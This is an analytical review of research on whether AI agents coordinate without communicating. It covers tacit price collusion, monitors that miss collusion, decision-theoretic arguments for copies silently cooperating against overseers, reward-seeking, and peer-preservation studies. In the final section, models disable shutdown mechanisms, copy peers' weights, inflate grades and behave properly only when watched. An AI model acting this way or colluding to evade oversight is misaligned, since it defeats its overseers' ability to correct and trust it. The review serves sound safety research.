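Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes problems that often arose because too many agents made the same choice. Thirty agents running on the same model started work on a shared software project at the same time. Eighteen of them created a separate line of work with the same name, "mvp-game-loop", although the number of possible names was practically unlimited. The coordination index for that choice is at least 0.35, even if the other twelve agents all chose different names. In another experiment,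 agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They all began to resend requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

### Why the results differ by task

The success of similar agents depends on whether they need to make the same choice and on how many options stand out. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, built a test that isolates these factors. Two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight targets, choosing at the same moment and without communicating. In one version, the pair collected a target only if both copies chose it, and in the other, only if exactly one did.

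With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the copies finished 96.7% of the games in which they had to choose the same target and 40.7% of those in which they had to split up. Yuan and colleagues then had each copy predict the other's move and respond to it. Success fell to 86.7% when the copies had to choose the same target but rose to 72.7% when they had to split up. The copies most needed accurate predictions when they had to split up, but their predictions in those games were only about 30% accurate, compared with more than 90% when they had to choose the same target.

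Prediction can hurt in the meeting game when several targets look equally good, because each copy breaks the tie at random and the two may choose different targets. In the splitting game, self-simulation can lead both copies to avoid the same target and then choose the same alternative.

Part of this failure is mathematical. Two agents that choose independently from the same probabilities can never be certain to differ, although they can be certain to match if all the probability lies on one option. With eight targets, their chance of differing is highest, at 7/8, when each target is equally likely to be chosen. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they must differ with eight targets left, then with six, four and two. The chance of this is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%, however capable the model is.

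Giving the copies something that distinguishes them overcomes this limit only if they also know how to use it. Yuan and colleagues gave each copy a publicly known label, such as leader or follower. With labels alone and randomness turned off, the copies still finished none of the splitting games. Success rose to over 99% in both kinds of game when the prompt also told each copy to work out a division of the whole job from the scene both could see, then take the part that went with its label. The public-signal route worked almost perfectly here, but the researchers had given both copies the rule for reading the signal.

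The same reasoning explains the other experiments. When models try to name the same number, they do well because one answer usually stands out. In the game with the light, two meanings are equally good, and the models choose differently. Agents naming their own lines of work needed different names, but they tended to choose the same obvious one. A group of copies is therefore most likely to coordinate silently on a simple action that all of them can take in the same way, such as leaving something unreported, and less likely to coordinate on one that requires each member to do a different job.

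### What happens as numbers grow

As in the earlier example of copies joining an action, a larger group is less likely to be unanimous but can still reach a large majority. If each of 50 agents independently picks the obvious option with probability 0.9, all 50 pick it only about 0.5% of the time, but at least 40 pick it about 99% of the time.

Both figures assume that the agents' choices vary independently. Copies with a shared prompt may instead all change their choices together when its wording changes. Hayler and colleagues renamed the two states of the light "red" and "blue" without changing the payoffs, and the GPT models began to pay for the wall more often. Researchers who test only one prompt could therefore see near-unanimity that disappears after a small edit, or miss agreement that a small edit would create.

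Larger groups do better when an agent needs to match only one of the others. In the quiz game that Tan and colleagues built, a copy that lacks an answer looks up a page title and finds the answer if any copy has posted it under that title. If each copy has a 10% chance of having posted the answer there, the chance that at least one of eight copies has done so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 64 copies, it is 99.9%.

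Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy that lacked an answer broke the rules by finding and using one that another copy had posted. Averaged over five models, the rate rose from 17% of opportunities with two copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. At 128 copies, it was 13% for Qwen3-32B and 93% for Gemma 3 27B, mostly because Qwen3-32B rarely posted anything. Among 14 models tested in groups of 16, the more capable ones did not use posted answers more often.

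Agents matched less often when they ran on different models. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B chose the same page title 64% of the time and two copies of Qwen3-8B did so 30% of the time, but one of each matched 5% of the time. Gemma most often chose the state's name followed by "Construction Employment Share", which Qwen seldom used, and Gemma never chose Qwen's most common title. A company that runs half its agents on a second model might therefore end up with two smaller groups that have difficulty matching each other's choices.

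In groups of up to 16 copies, a model's behavior in pairs predicted the group's result to within about two percentage points. In groups of 32 or more, most models broke the rule more often than their behavior in pairs predicted, because the copies were reading pages that many others had written on. When the researchers showed pairs of Gemma copies a page from a 64-player game, the share that posted their own answers rose from 20% to 63%.

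### When agents can see one another's choices

Several studies of group size involve agents that watch one another throughout. Their results apply to coordination through traces or public opinion but are weak evidence about agents that are cut off from one another. The same is true of results from sellers that match prices through a public listing.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave each agent one of two opinions, with no reason to prefer either. One at a time, agents saw a list of every other agent's current opinion and chose again. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to ½[1 + tanh(βm)]. Here m is the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first, and β is how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60% of agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2.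 An agent then chooses that opinion about 60% of the time when β is 1 and about 80% of the time when β is 3.5.

If the pull toward agreement, β, is below 1, the group never settles. The whole group agrees quickly only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. In most of the models, β fell as the group grew, so agreement became very unlikely beyond a certain size. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested.

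These are old models, and the limit may no longer hold. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured the same pull in Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500, and found that it stayed level or rose slightly as the groups grew. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can also give a group a preference that none of its members had alone, and that the effect of size is uneven and varies by model. Overseers who test agents only one at a time could miss such a preference. But agents that influence one another by sight need their choices to be visible somewhere, and overseers can usually look there too.

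### From picking a word to carrying out a plan

Most of the successes above involve a single choice between simple options. A plan contains many choices, and some depend on earlier ones. Suppose two copies match on each choice 72% of the time, the average that Ballestero and colleagues found for copies that were trying to match. Without feedback, they would match on all the choices in a ten-choice plan only about 4% of the time. Agents that can see the results of each step may recover from a mismatch, but this requires the steps to leave some kind of trace.

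Working together is hard even for agents that can talk. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on small mazes. A model working alone received two maps, each with about half the squares hidden. When two copies of a model worked together, each received one of the maps, and they could discuss every move in plain language. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one game, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and then column, but its partner read them as column and then row. The start and the goal had the same coordinates in either order, so the misunderstanding was not apparent at first.

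Anthropic saw similar problems in longer projects, where groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game, with a forum for organising the work. All the games were poor. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files but abandoned many of their changes when these conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files.

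An isolated coalition would not have the forum. Its members would also need a reason to take part in something risky, whereas agents that guessed wrong in these games lost only points. It is therefore much harder for many agents to silently do different things in the right order than for them all to do, or fail to do, the same simple thing. The difference may shrink as models improve at working together. In Anthropic's experiment, agents running on the newest model, Sonnet 5, completed most of their changes even though they were working on shared files.

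## Price collusion among agents that do not talk to each other

Pricing is the best-measured case of AI agents coordinating harmfully without exchanging messages. In a simulated market, researchers can calculate what competing sellers would charge and what a monopolist would charge, and see where the agents' prices fall between the two. Each agent in these studies sees at least some of the others' past prices, and the agents coordinate through these traces. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high in this way without agreeing to.

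### Why high prices can hold without an agreement

Suppose two shops sell similar goods and check each other's prices every morning. If one shop undercuts the other, it gains customers for a day, but then the other lowers its price too and both earn less than before. If each shop expects this response, both may keep their prices high without discussing it.

Whether this works depends on how much the sellers value future profit. C is a seller's profit per period while both keep prices high, D is its profit in the one period when it undercuts the other, and N is its profit per period when both compete. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, so a seller with a δ of 0.9 values a profit of 10 next period at 9 today.

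Suppose also that one price cut ends the high prices for good. Keeping the price high is then worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D now and N in every later period, or D + δN/(1 − δ). Undercutting does not pay if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With D = 10, C = 6 and N = 2, the threshold for δ is 4/8, or 0.5. At that value, keeping the price high and undercutting are both worth 12. A more patient seller, with a δ of 0.9, gets 60 from keeping its price high and 28 from undercutting. An impatient seller, with a δ of 0.3, does better by undercutting.

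Collusion requires more patience when the punishment is milder. If the price war in this example lasts only two periods, δ has to be at least 0.62. If it lasts one period, undercutting is always more profitable than colluding.

Meeting the condition makes high prices possible but does not guarantee them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) cites the folk theorem, a game theory result that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any average payoff. The paper also explains why the players must not know when the game will end. If they know which round is last, both sellers cut prices in it, because no later round remains in which to punish a cut. They then have no reason to keep prices high in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

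### From learning algorithms to language models

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can collude without being told to. Their sellers used Q-learning, in which a program tries many prices and keeps a running estimate of how profitable each one is. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level and answered price cuts with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested Q-learning sellers in the same market and found that profits were 86% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A seller that undercut its rival lost money, because the rival's next cut was 1.3 times as large.

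Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, which made some economists doubt that it mattered in practice. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, and reported that profit margins rose after stations adopted pricing software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software.

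Language models can set prices without special training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also an AI. Each unit cost the seller 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

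Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they told the agents not to undermine profitability, and in the second, they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the second prompt and were higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, prices averaged 1.79.

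The agents' notes occasionally mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such remarks affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, a small but clear effect.

The agents' response to patience only partly fits the theory. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price hardly changed. Prices did change when Keppo and colleagues gave agents running on DeepSeek-R1 definite time horizons. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, two short-sighted agents charged about the competitive price, and a mixed pair charged 10% more.

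### Whether the sellers punish undercutting

High prices do not prove that sellers are enforcing them by punishing price cuts. To test for punishment, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's next price in the two versions. In this market, even a seller that considers only current profit lowers its price by a little over a third of a rival's cut, so Tran and Yu counted only a larger response as punishment.

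Of nine language-model agents that had received instructions but no training in pricing, only GPT-5.2 punished a 10% price cut, which it matched in full. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues. Most of the other agents seemed to price by habit. For example, multiplying all amounts of money by ten changed where most of their prices fell between the competitive and monopoly levels, although it should matter no more than a change of currency.

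Tran and Yu also trained a small model against different rivals. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high but not to punish undercutting. Against a rival that often undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts. When copies of each version then played each other, both kinds of pair charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But only the second kind made undercutting unprofitable, and only in four of nine training runs.

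Overseers could try to break up the coordination by hiding each seller's prices from the others. This should undermine an arrangement that depends on punishment, but it might do nothing about a pricing habit that all copies of a model share.

### Larger markets, messages and pressure

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers and the differences between them:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
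|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two agents, one with less access to price data | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one to follow, so a difference in ability did not prevent collusion.

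*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) reports weaker collusion with three sellers than with two. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, Claude Sonnet 4.5's profits fell from 0.98 with two sellers to 0.36 with three, and GPT-5's fell from 0.56 to 0.27. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. In Lee and Park's market, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three, so prices have room to rise by a larger percentage with three sellers. The results for three sellers also varied widely between runs.

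Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them. Lin and colleagues had two agents decide how much of each of two products to make, with no way to send each other messages. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each agent settled on one product and never returned to the other, although returning would have raised its profit for a while. Buyers got about 27% less benefit than they would have under competition.

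Copies of a model usually find it hard to take different roles, as the previous section explained. Here, each agent could make one of the products at a cost of 49 instead of 50, and that difference was enough to give them a way to take different roles. They also had 50 rounds to see the results of their choices and adjust.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested how messages between sellers affected prices in auctions with five sellers and five buyers. Each item cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The average sale price was $90.52 when the sellers could message one another and $87.71 when they could not. Without messages, the sellers did not keep their asking prices above the competitive level after the first ten rounds.

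Pressure from the sellers' own side had a larger effect. In one version, a message from the company's chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy profit margins. In another, an AI overseer read the sellers' messages, and the sellers knew that they could lose their trading licences for colluding. They could send messages in all four versions:

| Condition | Average sale price |
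|---|---|
| Neither | $90.52 |
| Overseer only | $86.24 |
| Pressure only | $96.26 |
| Both | $96.16 |

The overseer lowered the price by about $4 without pressure but made almost no difference under pressure. It judged only the messages, so a seller could keep its price high without writing anything the overseer would object to. Some of the price increase may not have been collusion, since a seller under threat has its own reasons to refuse a low price. The high prices also did not clearly raise profits. Total profit averaged $378 under pressure alone and $451 with neither pressure nor an overseer, although both figures varied a lot between sessions.

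### Logging, revision and veto

The simplest response to collusion is to warn the agents. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with two stronger measures, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the prompt that had produced the higher prices for Fish and colleagues. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the agents scored 0.57 with no intervention and 0.24 when their instructions said that a regulator was monitoring the market. A penalty that reduced their profits when prices stayed high, without any explanation, lowered the score to 0.08. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the competitive level lowered the score below 0. Changing the agents' incentives therefore reduced prices more than a warning did, though each version was run only seven times.

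A regulator can also step in before a price takes effect. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, tested three forms of oversight in a repeated market with two sellers. With passive logging, the regulator only recorded what the agents did. With one-shot revision, an agent had one chance to change a price the regulator objected to. With a hard veto, the regulator blocked the price.

No method worked best for all three models. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level. Revision worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3 and pushed its prices below that level. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under every method. Overall, the veto had about twice the estimated effect of revision (a fall of 0.89 compared with 0.46 on the study's index of excess pricing), but a regulator that relied on the overall estimates would have chosen the wrong method for DeepSeek.

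Anto and Vazquez attribute the differences to each agent's "theory of the rule", which they inferred from how its private notes treated the regulator's actions. DeepSeek's notes treated the price limit as a target to overshoot, which may be why a single request to revise was enough to take its prices beyond the level the regulator wanted. GPT-5.4 mini's notes treated the limit as a maximum to stay just below, so its prices would stay too high wherever the limit itself was too high. Claude Sonnet 4's notes described the limit as something the agent had discovered about the market, so it would take a veto, like a failed sale, as evidence that the price was too high.

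The regulator could not reliably learn an agent's theory by asking. The agents kept private notes, wrote public justifications for their prices, and filled in a standard form field to disclose their strategy. Some public justifications left out strategic reasoning that was in the notes, a practice Anto and Vazquez call cosmetic compliance. In other cases, even the notes did not make the strategy clear. The form field was the most informative of the three, but none was reliable for every model.

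Lee and Park found a different problem with reading agents' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive of their nine models, wrote openly about cooperating on price. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account in its reasoning of what influenced its prices, but it also charged more than the competitive price. A monitor that checks only for dishonest reasoning would miss both models.

An organisation that runs agents on several models may therefore need to test its oversight on each model, and again after an update, since a new version might respond to the same rule differently.

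### Proving an agreement that never took place

Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and investigators look for evidence such as messages, meetings or exchanges of confidential data. Sellers that react independently to public prices may leave no such evidence, even if buyers pay as much as they would under a cartel.

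Intent is just as hard to prove. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it will collude, is firmly told no, and lets it set prices. If the merchant's competitors do the same, prices may rise even though everyone acted in good faith. In its case against RealPage, a company that makes rent-setting software, the US Department of Justice could focus on competitors sharing information. Stanford Law School's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* calls it an open question what regulators should do when they cannot document an agreement.

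One option is to regulate how firms deploy pricing agents. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that the same model can price competitively in one deployment and above the competitive level in another. In its simulated market, buyers kept 95% of the gains from trade with some pricing agents and 15% with another. The paper recommends that firms log the model version, prompt, market data, memory and recommended price, along with any changes people made.

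A company that oversees its own agents has an easier task than a regulator. If the agents' combined behaviour is harmful, the company can stop them without proving that they agreed on anything.

### How far the analogy goes

Sellers can punish one another because they can see one another's prices. Agents in separate sandboxes may have no way to tell which others have joined a coalition. To include this in the example, suppose the other seller notices a price cut only with probability q. The minimum δ for collusion then rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + q). If the chance of being noticed is one in four, δ has to be at least 0.8, and if there is no chance, undercutting is always more profitable.

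Most of the markets also had only two or three sellers, whereas a coalition might have hundreds of members. In Keppo and colleagues' market with five sellers, prices came close to the competitive level. Sellers meet repeatedly, but an attempt to defeat oversight might happen only once, with no later round in which to punish anyone.

These differences make a coalition held together by threats unlikely, but a coalition may not need threats. A seller that undercuts the others earns more that day, but an agent that refuses to help hide a fault may gain nothing by it unless the overseers reward agents that report collusion. Copies of a model might also act together because they share a disposition, much as Tran and Yu's sellers kept prices high without punishing anyone. Even in a one-off dilemma where each copy would gain by defecting, a copy might cooperate because it expects the others to choose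 as it does.

The most important difference is that the pricing agents were doing what their owners had asked. They were told to make money, high prices often served that goal, and the people harmed were buyers. In the auctions, prices rose most when the order to protect margins came from the sellers' own chief executive. Agents that turned against their overseers would need a common aim that their owners had not given them.

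## Whether agents would join together against their overseers

Being able to coordinate does not give agents a reason to join together against their overseers, and copies that all choose the same page title might also all refuse to deceive them. The third condition, a common aim that the overseers would reject, therefore needs its own evidence. That means finding out when joining others would serve an agent's purposes, whatever they are, and what would give many agents the same unwelcome purpose.

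### When it pays to cooperate with a copy

The standard model of this choice is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each decide once, without communicating, whether to cooperate with the other or defect. Suppose that both agents have broken a rule and that each can report the other for a reward. Keeping quiet counts as cooperating, and reporting counts as defecting. One agent's payoffs are:

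| | The other keeps quiet | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps quiet | 3 | 0 |
| Agent reports | 5 | 1 |

Reporting pays more whatever the other agent does, yet both agents are better off if both keep quiet than if both report.

If the other agent is a copy, it may well make the same choice. Let p be the probability that it does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice values keeping quiet at 3p. It values reporting at p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, because the copy will also report with probability p. Keeping quiet is worth more when 3p > 5 − 4p, which is when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

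Causal decision theorists reject this calculation. They argue that an agent should count only the effects of its choice, and that its choice may be evidence of what a copy does elsewhere but has no effect on it. If the copy keeps quiet with some fixed probability q, reporting is worth 1 + 4q and keeping quiet is worth 3q, so reporting is better by 1 + q for any q. Evidential decision theorists reply that two copies that reason causally get 1 each, while two that act on the correlation get 3 each.

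Even an agent that accepts the evidential argument may have no reason to cooperate. Suppose it knows that copies keep quiet 90% of the time and that the exceptions are due to chance. Two copies then make the same choice 82% of the time, which is more than 5/7. But the agent learns nothing about the other copy from its own choice, because the other copy keeps quiet with probability 0.9 either way. Reporting therefore has an expected value of 4.6, compared with 2.7 for keeping quiet.

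An agent's choice is useful evidence only if the agent is unsure what its copies tend to do, or if the same reasoning settles both choices and leaves little to chance. In the earlier example, the agent knew nothing about its copies' habits, and one decision raised its estimate that the next copy would decide the same way to 2/3, just short of the 5/7 threshold. If the agent first worked through the problem ten times, it would be surer that its copy will keep quiet, but its final choice would add little evidence, and reporting would look even better. Knowing its copies well can therefore remove an agent's reason to cooperate with them.

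### Superrationality and programs that read each other

Douglas Hofstadter was more optimistic in a 1983 *Scientific American* column, quoted in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017). He argued that if reasoning dictates an answer, every rational player will reach it independently. The players will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and they do better if they all cooperate. Hofstadter called this way of choosing superrationality. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) compares superrational players to the telepaths of *Star Trek*, who cannot defect without the other side defecting too. The players don't need telepathy because they apply the same logic to the same assumptions.

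*Superrational types* (2018) makes the idea precise for games in which all players have the same actions available. An action a* is superrationally justifiable if, for every player i and every action a,

πᵢ(a*, …, a*) ≥ πᵢ(a, …, a),

where πᵢ is player i's payoff. The rule compares only outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. It could lead a thousand copies to keep quiet together, but it cannot tell them how to divide up a job. It also depends on common knowledge that everyone reasons this way. An agent that cooperates without that knowledge may get 0.

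Program equilibrium gives agents a reason to cooperate that even a causal decision theorist can accept. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. The simplest program that sustains cooperation cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to another program, because the other player's program would then defect. But changing a single character in either program also ends the cooperation.

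*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that, roughly, cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Programs that simulated each other might never finish, because each simulation would contain another. Searching for proofs avoids this problem, thanks to a theorem in the logic of provability. Two of these programs will cooperate even if their code differs, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

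Working agents usually cannot read their own weights, let alone another agent's, and they have no proof of what a large neural network will do. At most, the operator may tell them in their instructions that the other agents run on the same model, and the operator can write this whether or not it is true.

In experiments, language models do not consistently follow any one of these theories. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers and generations differ in how much they cooperate, although they have become alike in competitive games. Za, Panos and Cuheln found that a model's belief about how the other player reasons matters more than whether the two are the same model. This finding is closer to superrationality than to comparing programs, and it suggests that operators could influence cooperation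 by changing what agents believe about one another.

The dilemma arises only because the agents' interests conflict. If two copies cared about the same outcome and not about what happened to themselves, neither would gain by reporting the other. They would still need enough other agents to take part.

### When an action needs many participants

Suppose that 100 agents could defeat a safeguard if at least 40 of them took part, and that each joins with probability 0.3. If they choose independently, 30 will join on average, and the chance of reaching 40 is about 2%. If they all make the same choice, the chance is 30%, because either everyone joins or nobody does.

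Choosing alike makes success more likely when independent agents would usually fall short, but less likely when they would usually have members to spare. For example, if each agent joins with probability 0.5, independent agents reach 40 members about 98% of the time, but agents that all choose alike do so only half the time.

Real groups may lie in between. For example, agents with the same model and instructions might choose alike, while separate groups choose independently of one another. With a joining probability of 0.3, the results are:

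| How the 100 agents choose | Chance that at least 40 join |
|---|---|
| All independently | 2% |
| In ten groups of 10 | 35% |
| In three groups of 33 or 34 | 22% |
| In two groups of 50 | 51% |
| All alike | 30% |

Two groups of 50 are the most dangerous arrangement in the table because either group is large enough to succeed without the other. If the attack needed 60 agents instead, both groups would have to join, and the same split would reduce the chance from 30% to 9%. The effect of using a second model therefore depends on how many agents an attack needs.

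These figures treat each agent's willingness as fixed, but it should depend on the odds of success. Suppose success is worth 1 to a participant, failure is worth -4 because the overseers retrain or delete it, and staying out is worth 0. Joining is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. An agent that expects the others to choose independently will stay out. So will a causal reasoner that expects all the others to choose alike, since it sees only a 30% chance that they will join. But an evidential reasoner with the same expectation can conclude that if it joins, all the others will too, and success is certain. Whether a coalition forms could therefore depend on which decision theory the agents follow.

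### The coordinated-attack problem

Computer scientists illustrate the risk of acting alone with two generals camped on opposite hills. The generals win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but will not attack without knowing that the proposal arrived. The second sends a confirmation but then needs to know that it arrived.

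No number of messages solves this problem. Suppose a plan always led the generals to make the same choice, and to attack once enough messages had arrived. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so the sender must attack either way. The receiver must then attack even if the message is lost, or the sender would attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and by the same argument so is every message before it. If the generals would not attack without any messages, no exchange of unreliable messages can make it safe for them to attack, because it cannot create the common knowledge they need.

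The two generals problem protects overseers less than it might appear to, even though agents that exchange no messages seem to be worse off than the generals. The problem shows that neither general can be certain the other will attack, but an agent that needs only an 80% chance of success could act on a strong expectation about what its copies will do. Training could also lead every copy to respond to the same cue, whereas the generals have no default plan to attack.

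The risk of acting alone deters open attacks more than it deters quiet failures to help the overseers. An agent that openly attacks a safeguard by itself will probably be caught, while one that leaves a fault unreported loses little if no other copy does the same.

### Whether reward-seeking gives agents a common aim

Reinforcement learning may give a model an unwanted aim. A grader scores the model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do what it thinks the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two look identical whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

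Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate a model's pursuit of reward from its deference to its developer. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing the job and keeping a promise to be honest. They planted the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

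They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on coding style also grew during training. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these results may overstate the effect in released models.

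Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained this way shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

Training on varied tasks may encourage reward-seeking because reward-seeking works on every kind of task. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. It can practice a trick specific to that task as often as it practices working out what the grader will reward. If the 10,000 attempts are spread across 1,000 kinds of task, the model can practice each trick only about ten times, but it can still practice reasoning about the grader on every attempt.

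*Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of this idea. Even if an AI seldom thinks about the grader at first, enough variety in training can make this its dominant habit. The result assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more general framework for measuring why traits become more common in training, and researchers could use such measurements to test arguments like this one.

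This kind of training does not always lead to reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the main effect. This was a small project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the details of training matter.

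Even if every copy were a reward-seeker, the copies might not share an aim, because each would want a high score for its own work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that one reward-seeking instance would readily report another for a reward. Such agents may also care little about anything after their current task, and overseers might easily satisfy them by giving them the scores they want.

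Redwood Research also describes two exceptions, both speculative, in which self-interested agents could cooperate against their overseers. A model might care about whether its developers keep using models that think as it does, rather than about its score. It might then hide another copy's misconduct, because discovery could lead the developers to retrain or withdraw every copy. Very capable reward-seekers might also conclude that seizing control of the scoring was the surest way to get high scores, and work together to do it.

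### How an unwanted aim could spread

Agents may also come to share an aim after they start work. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for a developer's own agents to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though it considers all such routes unlikely. One instance might develop an ambitious aim, by chance or while working on an ambitious task, and pass it to others through shared memory or files. Redwood Research's example of a chance trait spreading is a period when xAI's Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X.

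A larger group is more likely to contain an instance that develops such an aim. If one instance in 10,000 does so independently, the chance that at least one does is about 10% among 1,000 instances and 63% among 10,000. But that instance would still have to persuade the others, and it would leave text in the shared files that overseers could read. Because this route requires persuasion, it does not work for agents that have no contact at all.

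Traits can also pass from one model to another during training, through data that seem unrelated to them. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a model that favoured owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those lists. The second model came to favour owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect depended on the two models starting from the same or closely matched weights. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, so an unwanted trait could spread this way even if they filtered out every explicit sign of it.

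Training can also produce a broader tendency to misbehave. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in Anthropic's own training environments. Models that learned to exploit flaws in their scoring also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to be aligned. A later reproduction on open models consistently produced the cheating but found mixed evidence of the broader misbehaviour. Copies of a model with this tendency might all be willing to act against their overseers without a particular outcome in mind.

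### Whether agents protect one another

A disposition to help other AI systems would lead to a coalition more directly than wanting a high score would. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes three stages in which models first protect their own preferences from retraining, then use blackmail or espionage when threatened with replacement, and finally protect other models.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports the third kind of behaviour in all eight models tested. In its scenarios, a model had to grade another model's work or manage a server that stored the other model's weights. If it did its job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. The instructions only let the model learn whether its past dealings with the other had been cooperative, mixed or uncooperative. They did not ask it to prevent the shutdown.

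Some models raised another model's grade, disabled the shutdown mechanism, or copied the other model's weights to another server. Some behaved properly only when they believed people were watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials involving a peer it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part in shutting down another model and argued that the model deserved an appeal.

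Models also protected themselves more when they knew of another model. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1% when it did not. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that if it were shut down, its peer would "lose its partner".

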